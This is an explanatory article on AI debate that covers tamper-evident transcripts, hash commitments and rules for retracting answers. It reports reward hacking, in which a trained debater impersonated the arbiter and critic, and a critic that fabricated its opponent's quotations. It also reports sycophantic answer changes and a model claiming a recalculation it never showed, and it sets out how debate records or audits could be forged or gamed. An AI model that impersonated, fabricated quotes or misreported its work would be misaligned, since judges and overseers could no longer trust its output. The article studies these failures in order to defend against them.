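# Tamper-Evident Transcripts and Answer Commitments in AI Debate and Cross-Examination

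## Debate records and the ways they can fail

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for the supervisor to answer alone. Two systems argue over an answer, and a less capable judge, a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. Researchers at OpenAI proposed it in 2018 for training systems whose work people can no longer check directly. A later team there added cross-examination, in which one system questions the other about its earlier statements. With or without cross-examination, a debate produces a transcript, the ordered record of questions, answers and arguments.

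A debate transcript becomes the main evidence when the judge understands only part of the argument or decides weeks later. Anyone who can edit it can then change who appears to have won. The transcript matters much less when a competent judge follows the debate live. Two cryptographic tools can help detect changes. A commitment is a short value that fixes an answer now and lets others check it later. A tamper-evident transcript includes extra data that lets a reader detect later edits.

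### How a debate runs

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the simplest version of debate as a game in five steps. Both debaters see a question. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same. The debaters then take turns making statements, up to a limit. An arbiter (also called a judge or verifier) reads the question, answers and statements and picks a winner. The last step is a scoring rule that makes the game zero-sum, so each debater does well only by raising its own chance of winning.

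"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who would never have thought of passports can still evaluate Bob's reply.

The exchange follows a single path through what could be a huge tree of arguments, and neither debater lists the beaches or the average temperatures. Irving and colleagues reason that two strong opponents will steer toward the point on which the answer depends, provided that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they treat that condition as something to test in each setting. A record of such a debate has no padding. An ordinary report can lose a paragraph and still support its conclusion, but removing Bob's remark about expedited service from the debate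 record may reverse the result.

In free-form debate, dishonest debaters could escape refutation by shifting what their terms meant. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues give an example in *Writeup*, their account of experiments with human debaters at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. In a physics question about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, a debater could use "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone when defending one step of the argument, and the ice and air together when defending the next. Cross-examination lets the opponent question a copy of that debater from the moment it wrote the disputed statement, with no knowledge of anything that came later. The opponent learns which step to attack if the copy answers consistently, and can show the arbiter the contradiction if it doesn't.

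In theory, cross-examination greatly increases the range of questions debate can settle. With an idealised arbiter limited to polynomial time, plain debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Cross-examination extends this to NEXP, where a written-out solution may be exponentially long.

The practical rules that Barnes and colleagues arrived at also make the arbiter rely more on the record. Questioning happens outside the main thread, so the arbiter sees only the question-and-answer pairs that a debater chooses to quote. The arbiter may accept as true any claim that both debaters accept, and is instructed to assume, when no objection remains in dispute, that no obvious one was available. If someone deletes an objection from the transcript, the debater who raised it therefore appears to have conceded the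 point.

### A weak arbiter and an absent one

An arbiter is weak when it would answer the question less reliably than the debaters. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) deliberately created this situation at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as arbiter. The arbiter alone could solve about 67% of the validation problems. The model in training started slightly below that level and peaked at about 75% under debate. The arbiter's verdicts also kept tracking the correct answers for much longer than in a control condition where one system presented its solution and no critic replied.

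The researchers then weakened the arbiter further by switching off its reasoning step and limiting its reply to under fifty words. The critic began to bluff, routinely inventing direct quotations from its opponent, and it easily swayed the arbiter. Adding a rebuttal turn restored much of the lost accuracy, but a program could in principle catch fabricated quotations more simply by comparing each quotation with the logged turn. This check needs no mathematics, only a sound log.

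It is doubtful that weak arbiters check anything unprompted. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate helps on code and logic tasks when the critic is better than the arbiter at telling right answers from wrong and the arbiter treats the critic's speeches as claims to verify. Debate had no effect in two of their five model pairings, and in those two the arbiter's rate of checking fell by tens of percentage points once the transcript included a critic's speeches. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a related difference between people and weaker models.

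A debate has no arbiter when nobody decides it while it runs. Irving and colleagues expected that, after training, a debate could stop once the debaters had stated their answers, leaving no exchange to record. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), debaters A and B still run the protocol on each new problem, but without human feedback. The user trusts A's output as long as B neither aborts nor points out a flaw.

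When there is no arbiter and an answer is accepted unless B objects, removing B's objection from the record turns a rejected answer into an accepted one, whereas with an arbiter it weakens B's case.

The formal model also makes plain why order counts. Leaving aside A's knowledge of human judgement, the message that A sends in round *i* is a function of the input *x* and of every message from earlier rounds:

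a⁽ⁱ⁾ = A(x, a⁽¹⁾, b⁽¹⁾, …, a⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾, b⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾)

The same holds for B. If someone changes an early message, the later ones reply to something that nobody sent. B's message in a round does not depend on A's message in that round, so a record that does not clearly separate the rounds can make B appear to have ignored a point it had not yet received.

The record may show no objection from B for several reasons. A may be right. B may suspect a flaw but be unable to find it, which happens with what *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) calls obfuscated arguments, where locating the error would take either debater an infeasible amount of computation. Or B may have objected, but the objection is missing from the record. Good record-keeping can rule out only the last possibility.

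Many arrangements fall between having a live arbiter and having none. Buhl and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, envisage debates over a deployed system's answers, with periodic retraining. In the recursive debate they describe, the debaters move to smaller and smaller sub-problems, and the human decides only the final one. The turns that connect this sub-problem to the original answer may then go unread until a reviewer, someone who reads the record after the debate is over, looks for them.

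### Seven failures, and who could cause them

Four parties handle a debate record. The debaters write most of it. A questioner asks the questions in cross-examination. This is often the opposing debater, but it can be a person. The host runs the machines that carry and store the exchange. The developer trains the debaters and decides which debates to run and which to publish. One company may well be both host and developer.

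| Failure | In the vacation debate | Who could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered turn | Bob's "two weeks" becomes "ten weeks", and his reply collapses. | Host or developer; a debater or questioner who passes on an edited copy |
| Deleted turn | Alice's passport objection disappears, and Bali seems to stand unchallenged. | Host or developer; a questioner who shares an excerpt |
| Reordering | Bob's remark on expedited service moves ahead of Alice's objection, which now reads as the last word. | Host; anyone who compiles an export |
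| Missing ending | The copy stops at Alice's objection, before Bob's reply. | Host; a debater or questioner who presents a fragment as the whole |
| Split view | The traveller receives a transcript with Bob's reply, and the reviewer one without it. | Host |
| Forged speaker | A line conceding that Alaska is better appears under Bob's name. | Host; a debater that writes the line inside its own turn |
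| Unreported runs | Ten debates take place, and the reader hears only of the one that Alaska won. | Developer or questioner |

If turns are numbered, deleting one from the middle of a transcript leaves a gap in the numbering, but cutting off the end does not. Either can happen without malice, through a crashed process or a dropped connection. In a debate without an arbiter, a missing ending may also leave a reader unable to tell whether B aborted, which counts against A, or had nothing to add.

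Ordinary chatbot logs already face most of these threats. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026), a design for verifiable transcripts of conversations with language models, assumes that either side may be dishonest. A user may disclose only parts of a conversation or invent context to blame the server for a bad output. The server may forge, delete or modify entries, show incompatible histories to two devices of the same user, or drop and rearrange material when producing a shared link or a PDF. It may also try to evade a consistency check by giving a device an outdated history first and adding the omitted entries later.

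Xing and colleagues note that the plaintiffs in two American lawsuits, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, submitted complete conversation records as evidence. They add that the authenticity of such records depends on seized devices, trust in the platform's logs or later admissions. The records have no cryptographic guarantee. Debate adds parties with a stake in the result, since one debater's loss is the other's gain.

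The forged speaker listed in the table has appeared in training. In the control condition of Kenton and colleagues, where the system called Alice had no opponent, Alice learned to insert commentary into its solutions that impersonated the arbiter or the absent critic, Bob. About 90% of its outputs contained such impersonation when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by the 60% mark. The behaviour coincided with high reward for wrong answers, and it did not persist in the same form once a real critic took part. Alice did not need to break into a log, because a reader of flat text has trouble telling who is speaking.

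Unreported runs can be legitimate. The rules of Barnes and colleagues let a debater ask its cross-examination question a moderate number of times, such as ten, and choose which answer to show. This is meant to expose an opponent with no fixed position. But if an honest opponent gives a damaging answer by mistake one time in ten, ten independent attempts will produce at least one such answer with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, about 65%. A reader who sees that answer without the number of attempts cannot tell whether it was a rare slip or the opponent's settled view.

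### What tamper evidence promises

Work on logs kept by untrusted parties usually starts from the design in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, USENIX Security Symposium, 2009). Crosby and Wallach consider it impractical to prevent a dishonest log keeper from destroying or altering records, so they aim to make tampering detectable (tamper-evident) rather than impossible (tamper-proof). In their model, a log that nobody audits is not tamper-evident, whatever its data structure, and at least one auditor must be incorruptible.

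Certificate Transparency, a scheme for publicly logging the certificates that identify websites, works on the same understanding. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), which specifies the scheme's second version, says that the logs do not prevent an authority from issuing a bad certificate. They record it accurately, which lets the owner of the affected website find out.

If Alice wins a debate with a made-up figure for passport delays and Bob misses it, a flawless transcript still preserves the false figure. Xing and colleagues distinguish checking that an input and output belong to a signed, unaltered history from checking that the reasoning in that history is sound. Their system attempts only the first. This limited check is useful because a reviewer who looks up passport delays a month later will know exactly what Alice claimed, and nobody can substitute a better claim unnoticed.

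The same limit applies when entries are submitted. Crosby and Wallach's guarantee begins once an entry is correctly in the log. They trust submitters to follow the insertion procedure and acknowledge that a malicious one could submit garbage.

### Hashes, signatures and Merkle trees

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. The same message always gives the same hash, but changing one letter gives a hash that looks unrelated. Log designs assume that the function has two properties. Second-preimage resistance means that, given one message, nobody can feasibly find a different message with the same hash. This stops a host from swapping an existing turn for another. Collision resistance is a stronger property, which means that nobody can feasibly find any two messages with the same hash. Debates need it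 as well because a debater could otherwise prepare two versions of a turn with the same hash, log that hash, and later produce whichever version suits it.

A digital signature ties a message to whoever holds a particular private key. The signer uses that key to produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature on a new message, and the signer cannot plausibly disown a message already signed. If two debaters, Alice and Bob, each sign their own turns, Alice can still write "Bob concedes" in the middle of her turn, but those words will carry her signature. This assumes that the public key belongs to the named party and that nobody else holds the private key. AI debaters usually run on someone else's machines, and a host that holds both debaters' keys can sign any message as either one.

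Checking a long record turn by turn is slow, and sometimes a reviewer should see one turn and not the rest. A Merkle tree addresses both problems. It hashes every turn, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, represents the whole transcript. Changing a turn changes its hash and every hash above it. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* describes this effect for a four-record log.

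Suppose that the vacation debate runs to eight turns and a reviewer wants proof that turn 4, Bob's remark about expedited service, belongs to it. Write H for the hash function, ‖ for joining strings end to end, h4 for the hash of turn 4, and h34 for the hash that covers turns 3 and 4. The reviewer already has the root from a source they trust. The host sends the text of turn 4 and three sibling hashes: h3, h12 and h5678. The reviewer then computes, following the definition of Laurie and colleagues:

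- h4 = H(0x00 ‖ turn 4)
- h34 = H(0x01 ‖ h3 ‖ h4)
- h1234 = H(0x01 ‖ h12 ‖ h34)
- root = H(0x01 ‖ h1234 ‖ h5678)

If the last value equals the trusted root, turn 4 is in the transcript. The three sibling hashes form an inclusion proof of 96 bytes, at 32 bytes each. The reviewer has read none of the other seven turns. The proof also establishes the turn's position, because the number of turns fixes the shape of the tree, and the left-or-right order of the hashes at each level corresponds to one of the eight places. Moving Bob's remark ahead of Alice's objection would change the root.

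The single-byte prefix 0x00 marks a turn, and 0x01 marks a pair of hashes. Without these prefixes, a cheat could pass off the joined string h3 ‖ h4 as the text of a turn in a shorter transcript with the same root.

Each doubling of the transcript adds one hash to the proof, so 1,024 turns need ten hashes, or 320 bytes. The number of entries need not be a power of two. In the seven-entry example that Laurie and colleagues work through, the proof for the last entry needs only two sibling hashes. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach report a 3 KB proof from their prototype. A plain hash chain, in which each entry carries the hash of the one before, might require 800 MB.

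This check depends on getting the root from a trusted source, because a host that rewrites turn 4 can recompute the root and supply a valid inclusion proof for the new text. Readers can detect the change only if they kept the earlier root or require a signature that the host cannot produce alone. Xing and colleagues therefore require both the user and the server to sign the root. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft standard for website certificates, combines an inclusion proof with the issuer's signature on a view of its log and further signatures from parties that check the log's operation.

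Some failures in the table can occur even when the tree is correct. The first three turns of the vacation debate form a valid tree with a valid root, and nothing in that tree shows that a fourth turn followed. A host can also keep two trees and show each to a different reader. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this problem for certificate logs, and conclude that without some further mechanism readers have to treat the log as a trusted third party. Unreported runs also go undetected, because each of the ten debates has its own valid root.

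## What changes when a debater must fix its answer first

A reliable transcript shows whether and when a debater changed its answer, but it doesn't discourage the change. A debater that can change its answer freely is hard to refute, because each objection addresses an answer it has already abandoned. A protocol can prevent this by requiring the debater to fix its answer before questioning begins, either by stating it openly or by making a cryptographic commitment that hides it until later. This requirement makes lying harder, but it can also penalise a debater that honestly corrects a mistake.

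### Why a liar keeps its options open

Suppose a hidden picture shows the digit 5, and a dishonest debater wants the judge to believe it shows a different digit. The honest debater may reveal only one piece of the picture. One piece rules out a 6 but would fit an 8, and another rules out an 8 but would fit a 6. If the dishonest debater has already declared 6 or 8, the honest debater wins by revealing the piece that rules out that digit. But if the dishonest debater can wait until the piece is revealed, it will name whichever digit is still possible, and the honest debater will lose whichever piece it reveals.

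The general difference lies in what the honest debater needs in order to win:

- When the liar declares first, the honest debater needs, for each possible lie, some line of argument that defeats it.
- When the liar can wait, the honest debater needs a single line of argument that defeats every possible lie.

An honest debater that can do the second can always do the first, but the reverse is often untrue. Irving and colleagues connect this to their case for short debates, since a declared argument leaves fewer alternatives to cover.

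A declared lie also forces the liar into further lies. Irving and colleagues imagine two debaters, Alice and Bob, who can see a photograph of a cat, while the judge cannot see the photograph. Bob has claimed it shows a dog. When Alice marks a small rectangle and says its centre is the cat's green eye, Bob has to call it a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob must then explain the neighbouring pixels too, and Alice can eventually reveal one that contradicts him.

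Fixing an answer first constrains a debater very little if it can later change what its words mean, for example by reinterpreting "the iceberg" halfway through the debate. For this reason, some protocols also question a copy of the debater.

### The hidden-digit experiment

Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to measure the effect of declaring an answer first. They first trained a judge, a small image-recognition network, to name a digit from only a few randomly chosen nonzero pixels. It was right 48.2% of the time with 4 pixels and 59.4% with 6. They then kept the judge fixed during the experiment.

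Two debaters saw the full image. The researchers assigned one to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing one nonzero pixel at a time to the judge, up to a total of 4 or 6. The debaters could pick misleading pixels but could not misreport them. At the end the judge gave each digit a score.

When the debaters had to precommit, each declared a digit before the first pixel was revealed, and the judge compared only those two digits' scores. Otherwise, the judge picked the highest-scoring of all ten digits, and the liar won if that pick was wrong.

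Both debaters chose their pixels by Monte Carlo tree search rather than with a trained model. The search simulates many continuations of a game and concentrates on the promising ones. Each move used 10,000 simulations, or rollouts, and the judge scored the end of each. For precommitment, the researchers played separate games for each of the nine false digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine lies succeeded. They averaged three games per lie so that the liar would not gain an advantage from taking the best of nine noisy results.

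| Pixels | Judge alone | Who moves first | Honest wins, no precommitment | Honest wins, precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | Honest | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | 48.2% | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 48.2% | Mean | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | Honest | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | 59.4% | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 59.4% | Mean | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Precommitment cut the liar's share of wins from 40.3% to 14.8% with 4 pixels, and from 25.6% to 11.1% with 6. It helped the honest player more than two extra pixels did, since the honest player won more often with 4 pixels when the liar had to declare its answer first than with 6 pixels when it didn't. Averaging over three games made little difference. Without it, the honest player's mean win rates under precommitment were 83.8% with 4 pixels and 87.7% with 6, compared with 85.2% and 88.9% with averaging.

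Precommitment also removed most of the advantage of moving second. With 4 pixels, the honest player's win rate was 17.4 percentage points higher when it moved second if the liar did not declare its digit in advance, and 2.9 points higher if the liar did. The last pixel matters most when the liar can still use it to decide which digit to support.

The comparison probably overstates what precommitment would add to a debate in words. When the judge picks among ten digits, a liar that never names one is in the same position as a liar that names one after the last pixel. In a conversation, by contrast, the judge sees a debater switch stories and may hold it against the debater.

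The task is also artificial in other ways. The search had full access to the judge on the test images, so the debaters played almost optimally against that judge, which trained models may not manage. Debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels, which made some lies easier. For example, it was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 because the honest player could not reveal black pixels where an 8 would have been white. The honest player also always knew the digit, so it never had a mistake to correct and lost nothing by fixing its answer first.

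### How often language models change their answers

Language models can give up right answers when challenged. Earlier tests often challenged them with lines like "Are you sure?", which mix social pressure with content. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tried to isolate the effect of content. Models wrote short arguments for wrong options in 2,052 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. In a fresh session, a model answered each question and, if it was right, saw one of these arguments. With reasoning modes switched off, Qwen3.5-35B abandoned 17.5% of its right answers, GPT-5.1 23.4% and Llama-3.1-8B 97.3%.

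Telling a model that it had written the argument in an earlier session raised the rate by 7.1 points on average, and by 18.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B. An opponent in a debate could exploit this by falsely attributing a bad argument to the debater it is questioning. A signed record of who wrote what lets others catch the false attribution.

These figures cover only right answers. Whether a model should be free to revise also depends on how often it repairs wrong ones. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) defines a harmful revision rate, the share of right answers that become wrong, and a beneficial revision rate, the share of wrong answers that become right. Call them *h* and *b*, and let *p* be the share of answers that were right at first. Accuracy after revision is then

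p(1 − h) + (1 − p)b

and revision helps only when *p* is below b / (b + h).

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports both rates for two models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Under pushback, Qwen2.5-1.5B dropped 41.8% of its right answers and corrected 12.5% of its wrong ones, while Llama-3.2-1B dropped 43.1% and corrected 14.0%. The formula gives break-even points of 23% and 24%, so holding these models to their first answers improves accuracy if more than about a quarter of those answers were right. Part of the imbalance arises because a question has many possible wrong answers but only one right one.

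Revision can also improve a model's accuracy. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) studies models that reconsider their answers without an opponent. On a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 381 wrong answers and changed 44 right ones to wrong, so a ban on changes would have left it with 337 fewer correct answers. On a set of yes/no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 122 and changed 159 to wrong, so a ban would have left it with 37 more correct answers.

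The effect of a challenge depends heavily on whether it contains evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. When a user only suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure, the models dropped between 17.1% and 73.6% of their right answers. When the user supplied a relevant reference note, they corrected between 53.7% and 64.1% of their wrong ones. All four models corrected fewer wrong answers when the user presented the same note as a personal opinion.

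Ma and colleagues then trained the models to resist pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama-3.1-8B became 32.9 points less likely to yield without evidence, but also about 50 points less likely to accept a correction backed by evidence. Training for both goals together reduced this tradeoff but did not eliminate it. Training debaters to resist pressure therefore seems a poor substitute for a rule about what they may change.

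Larger models also differ in whether they give up right or wrong answers more readily under pushback. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations with eleven frontier models, with and without a single line of pushback, to subtract the changes a model makes when simply asked again. Six of the models also took an arithmetic test with known answers. When faced with a fairly confident opposing opinion, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, by 51.1 percentage points. Haiku 4.5, from the same company, gave up right answers more readily, by 16.5 points.

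The replies suggest why. Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the calculation when challenged, and under four of the six politely worded challenges, at least 84% of its replies with visible work ended on the correct side. In one transcript, Haiku 4.5 announced a recalculation, showed none, and replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Banning answer changes would keep Haiku 4.5 from abandoning many right answers, but it would also block many of Sonnet 4.6's corrections. Both models ran without visible reasoning before they answered, so they might behave differently when they can think first.

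### What a fixed answer can cost

Irving and colleagues conclude that Bob should win the vacation debate if Alice proposes Alaska, Bob counters with Bali, and Alice then says, "Wait, no…Hawaii!", because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. They acknowledge that this outcome would be unnatural between people, who learn from each other as they argue. But their reasoning concerns the end of training, when both debaters already use their best arguments and have nothing left to learn.

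A model that is still in training, or facing a question near the limit of its ability, may well discover halfway through the debate that its answer is wrong. If changing the answer means certain defeat, and defending it might succeed against a weak arbiter, the scoring rewards the model for lying, which the rule was meant to prevent.

Attaching the reasoning to a committed answer can make a model even less likely to give up a wrong answer. In a small experiment with Sonnet 4.6, Huang and Zhang replaced the model's committed answer with a full derivation that contained one corrupted step. When a user disputed the result, the model was 29 to 41 points less likely to abandon the wrong answer than when it had committed to a wrong value alone. A correct derivation also made the model less likely to abandon right answers, although that effect was unclear on fresh problems.

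A debater can avoid some of the drawbacks of committing early by stating its uncertainty before the debate starts. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater that admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. They also suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point when an argument combines several weak pieces of evidence. A debater that commits to "probably Alaska, 60%" has less to take back when Bob raises a good objection. But if admitting ignorance is too easy, debaters will do it on every hard question, and the debate becomes useless.

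### Retraction in formal dialogue theory

Philosophers who study argument faced the same difficulty decades ago. Charles Hamblin's book *Fallacies* (1970) described dialogues as games in which each speaker has a commitment store, a public list of the statements they currently stand by. Caminada's *On the formalization Socratic dialogue* describes a commitment as a party's official point of view, which it is willing to defend under questioning whether or not it privately believes it.

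Caminada shows how cross-examination uses the store. A speaker claims that there will be a lasting tax cut. Under questioning, the speaker agrees that a tax cut would produce a budget deficit and that a deficit would bring a fine from the European Union, then has to concede that the fine leaves no room for the tax cut. The speaker's store now contains both the claim and its denial. In another version, the speaker legitimately avoids the contradiction by arguing that the fine won't follow, since France and Germany have deficits too. If speakers could also avoid it by quietly dropping the original claim, no questioner could ever complete a refutation.

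Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, describes a dilemma about letting speakers withdraw commitments. In one of Hamblin's systems, both speakers can keep withdrawing commitments forever with the move "No commitment". But a discussion that resolves a disagreement has to end with someone retracting either a claim or a doubt. Hamblin's system even requires a speaker confronted with two contradictory commitments to drop one of them. Krabbe adds that keeping an accurate record of commitments doesn't solve the problem, because the other side still loses a premise it was relying on, even when nobody denies that the speaker once accepted it.

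His solution, which builds on *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), his book with Douglas Walton, depends on the type of commitment:

- An assertion is a claim that the speaker must defend if challenged. The speaker may withdraw it without justification, but withdrawing the main claim loses the dispute over it.
- A free concession is something the speaker accepts for the sake of argument. In a relaxed discussion the speaker may take it back.
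- A presumption holds for both sides until someone refutes it, and a speaker who withdraws it must explain why.
- A fixed concession holds for the whole dialogue. Anyone who rejects it has left that dialogue.

AI debates contain all of these. For instance, when an arbiter accepts a fact because both debaters accept it, the fact works much like a presumption, and a debater that later disowns it should have to give a reason. The kind of dialogue also matters. Krabbe allows more retraction in exploratory discussion than in a rigorous exchange about one point, and *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies* (Walton, 1993) explains several classic fallacies as shifts from one type of dialogue to another. Debaters therefore need to know before they start which statements will bind them.

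Withdrawing one statement can undermine others. In Krabbe's running example, Peter says the good skating weather will last because John told him the almanac predicts it. Olga doubts the almanac, so Peter drops it and points to weather reports instead. John's reliability no longer matters, since it supported only the argument Peter has abandoned. If Olga keeps pressing him about John, she is attacking a position he no longer holds.

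### A correction that leaves the original in place

Dialogue systems treat withdrawn statements differently. In *Risk Agoras* (2013), a model of scientific debate about risks, a retraction removes the entry from the speaker's commitment store. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025) only allows additions to its commitment store. In *Agreement and Disputes in Dialogue* (2008), Lascarides and Asher also extend their representation of a dialogue without ever revising it, even when a speaker denies something said earlier.

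The two approaches are compatible if the transcript and the commitment store are separate. The transcript lists everything that anyone said and only grows. The store lists what a debater stands by now, and anyone can compute it from the transcript. Write *L* for the transcript, *C* for one debater's store, and D(p) for a statement *p* together with the reasons that fall with it. If the debater replaces *p* with *q* in a new entry *m*, then

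L′ = L ‖ m

C′ = (C \ D(p)) ∪ {q}

so *p* leaves the store but stays in the transcript. A workable rule for corrections then has these parts:

1. The debater's answer enters the transcript before the first question, and nobody deletes or overwrites an entry afterwards.
2. A correction is a new entry signed by the same debater. It identifies the earlier statement, gives the replacement if there is one, and cites the question or evidence that prompted the change.
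3. Reasons that served only the withdrawn statement leave the store with it.
4. If the main answer changes, the opponent gets a fresh allowance of turns against the new one.
5. Anyone may cite the original to show what the debater said and when, but not as its present position.

A correction also has to refer to something the debater still holds. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), which tracks commitments in conversations with language models, applies the same condition by letting a speaker retract only statements it is committed to.

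The vacation debate would then look like this if Alice changed her mind:

| Entry | Added to the transcript | What Alice stands by afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice answers Alaska | Alaska |
| 2 | Bob answers Bali | Alaska |
| 3 | Alice: the passport won't arrive in time for Bali | Alaska; passport too late for Bali |
| 4 | Bob: expedited service takes two weeks | Alaska; passport too late for Bali |
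| 5 | Alice replaces entry 1 with Hawaii, citing entry 4 | Hawaii; passport too late for Bali |
| 6 | Bob begins a fresh set of turns against Hawaii | Hawaii; passport too late for Bali |

The fresh turns in part 4 preserve most of the benefit of declaring first. In the example of the hidden 5, a liar that switches from 6 to 8 after seeing the evidence would win if the debate ended there. If the honest debater gets another turn, it reveals the piece that rules out 8. These turns make the debate longer, and a protocol may have to limit the number of corrections so that a liar can't exhaust its opponent.

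The scoring also has to change, or no debater will withdraw its answer. Suppose a debater scores 1 for successfully defending its original answer, 0 for failing, and *w* for withdrawing it. The opponent receives the rest of the point, so the game stays zero-sum. A debater that expects to win with probability *q* does better to withdraw when *q* is below *w*. If *w* is 0, as in the strict version of the game, withdrawing never improves a debater's expected score. If *w* is 0.3, a debater that gives itself a 20% chance of winning withdraws, while one that gives itself a 60% chance continues the debate.

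Setting *w* too high would encourage debaters to answer carelessly at first and to give up correct answers. It would also reduce what opponents gain from a withdrawal. Even when *w* is 0.3, an opponent earns 0.7 by pressuring a debater into withdrawing a correct answer, and the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained against a weakened arbiter learned to bluff for a similar reward. The best value probably differs between a model like Sonnet 4.6, which tends to recalculate when challenged, and one like Haiku 4.5, which often gives in.

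## Committing to an answer with a hash and opening it later

To enforce a rule about changing answers, a protocol needs proof of the first answer. A debater can provide this proof by signing and publishing the answer or, if the answer must stay hidden for a while, by publishing a hash of it and revealing the answer later.

### Commit, question, open

Suppose that Alice has settled on Alaska in the vacation debate, and Bob should question her before he learns her answer. The exchange has four steps:

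1. Both sides agree on a session identifier, a name for each role and an exact way of turning an answer into bytes.
2. Alice draws *r*, a fresh random value of 256 bits (32 bytes), and keeps it secret. She computes the commitment below, signs it and sends it to Bob.
3. Bob asks about her budget, her dates and the weather she likes. The questions and replies enter the transcript after *c*.
4. Alice opens the commitment by sending *r* and "Alaska". Bob recomputes the hash. If it equals *c*, Alice chose her answer before she heard his questions.

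c = H(session ‖ role ‖ round ‖ r ‖ answer)

If the hashes differ, the opening fails, and the protocol should treat Alice as if she had given no answer.

The guarantee depends on step 2 coming before step 3. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, show how the wrong order undermines audits in which a company proves that its secret AI model is accurate or fair. The company commits to the model so that it cannot swap in another one after the audit. But if it sees the test data before committing, it can forge training data that produce a model tailored to the test. In one attack, a model passed an audit that required 99% accuracy, then scored about 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution. The attack did not break the commitment, because the model was already tailored to the test when the company committed to it. A debater that learns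 the questions before committing can similarly tailor its answer.

### What hiding and binding assume

A commitment must be hiding and binding. Hiding means that *c* reveals nothing about the answer before the debater opens it. Binding means that the debater cannot feasibly open the same *c* to two different answers.

Binding follows from collision resistance, because two valid openings would be two different inputs with the same hash. With SHA-256, a general search for such a pair takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

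Hiding needs a stronger assumption than collision resistance. If a function appended the last letter of a message to the message's SHA-256 hash, collisions would be as hard to find as before, but every commitment to "yes" would end in "s". *Verifiable Exponential Mechanism for Median Estimation* (2025), which uses hash commitments to protect private data, therefore relies on the random oracle model for hiding. This model treats the hash function as returning a uniformly random output for each new input. No real function does that exactly, but cryptographers commonly accept the model as an approximation for well-tested hash functions.

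Keeping the answer hidden also depends on *r*. Suppose the question has a yes/no answer and Alice leaves *r* out. Bob already knows the session, role and round, so he can hash them with "yes" and then with "no" to see which result equals *c*. A 20-bit random value would raise his work to about two million hashes, which an ordinary computer finishes in seconds. A 256-bit random value makes the search infeasible.

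Alice needs a new *r* for each commitment because opening a commitment reveals its *r*. If she reused it, Bob could test guesses at her next answer against her new commitment. The value should come from a proper random number generator, because a language model asked to name a random number tends to favour a few numbers.

None of this hides Alice's answer from someone who can see her working. A host that runs both debaters can read her answer before she hashes it. Irving and colleagues suggest giving each debater the other's activations (the numbers a network computes internally) from earlier steps, partly because that would make intentional lies trivial to discover. A debater could then hide an answer for no more than one step.

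If Alice and Bob were colluding, Alice could also privately prove her answer to Bob by giving him the answer and its random value. *Accord* (Schuh, 2026) describes a system on the Solana blockchain in which randomly drawn jurors settle disputes by secret vote, and a juror can prove a vote to someone else in the same way.

### Copied commitments and ambiguous bytes

Suppose the debaters used the simpler formula H(r ‖ answer). Alice publishes her commitment, and Bob, who has no idea what to answer, publishes the same 32 bytes. When Alice opens hers, Bob repeats her *r* and "Alaska", and his opening is valid too. He has committed to the same answer as a stronger opponent without breaking the hiding property. Including the role in the hash prevents this, because the copied commitment then opens only as Alice's.

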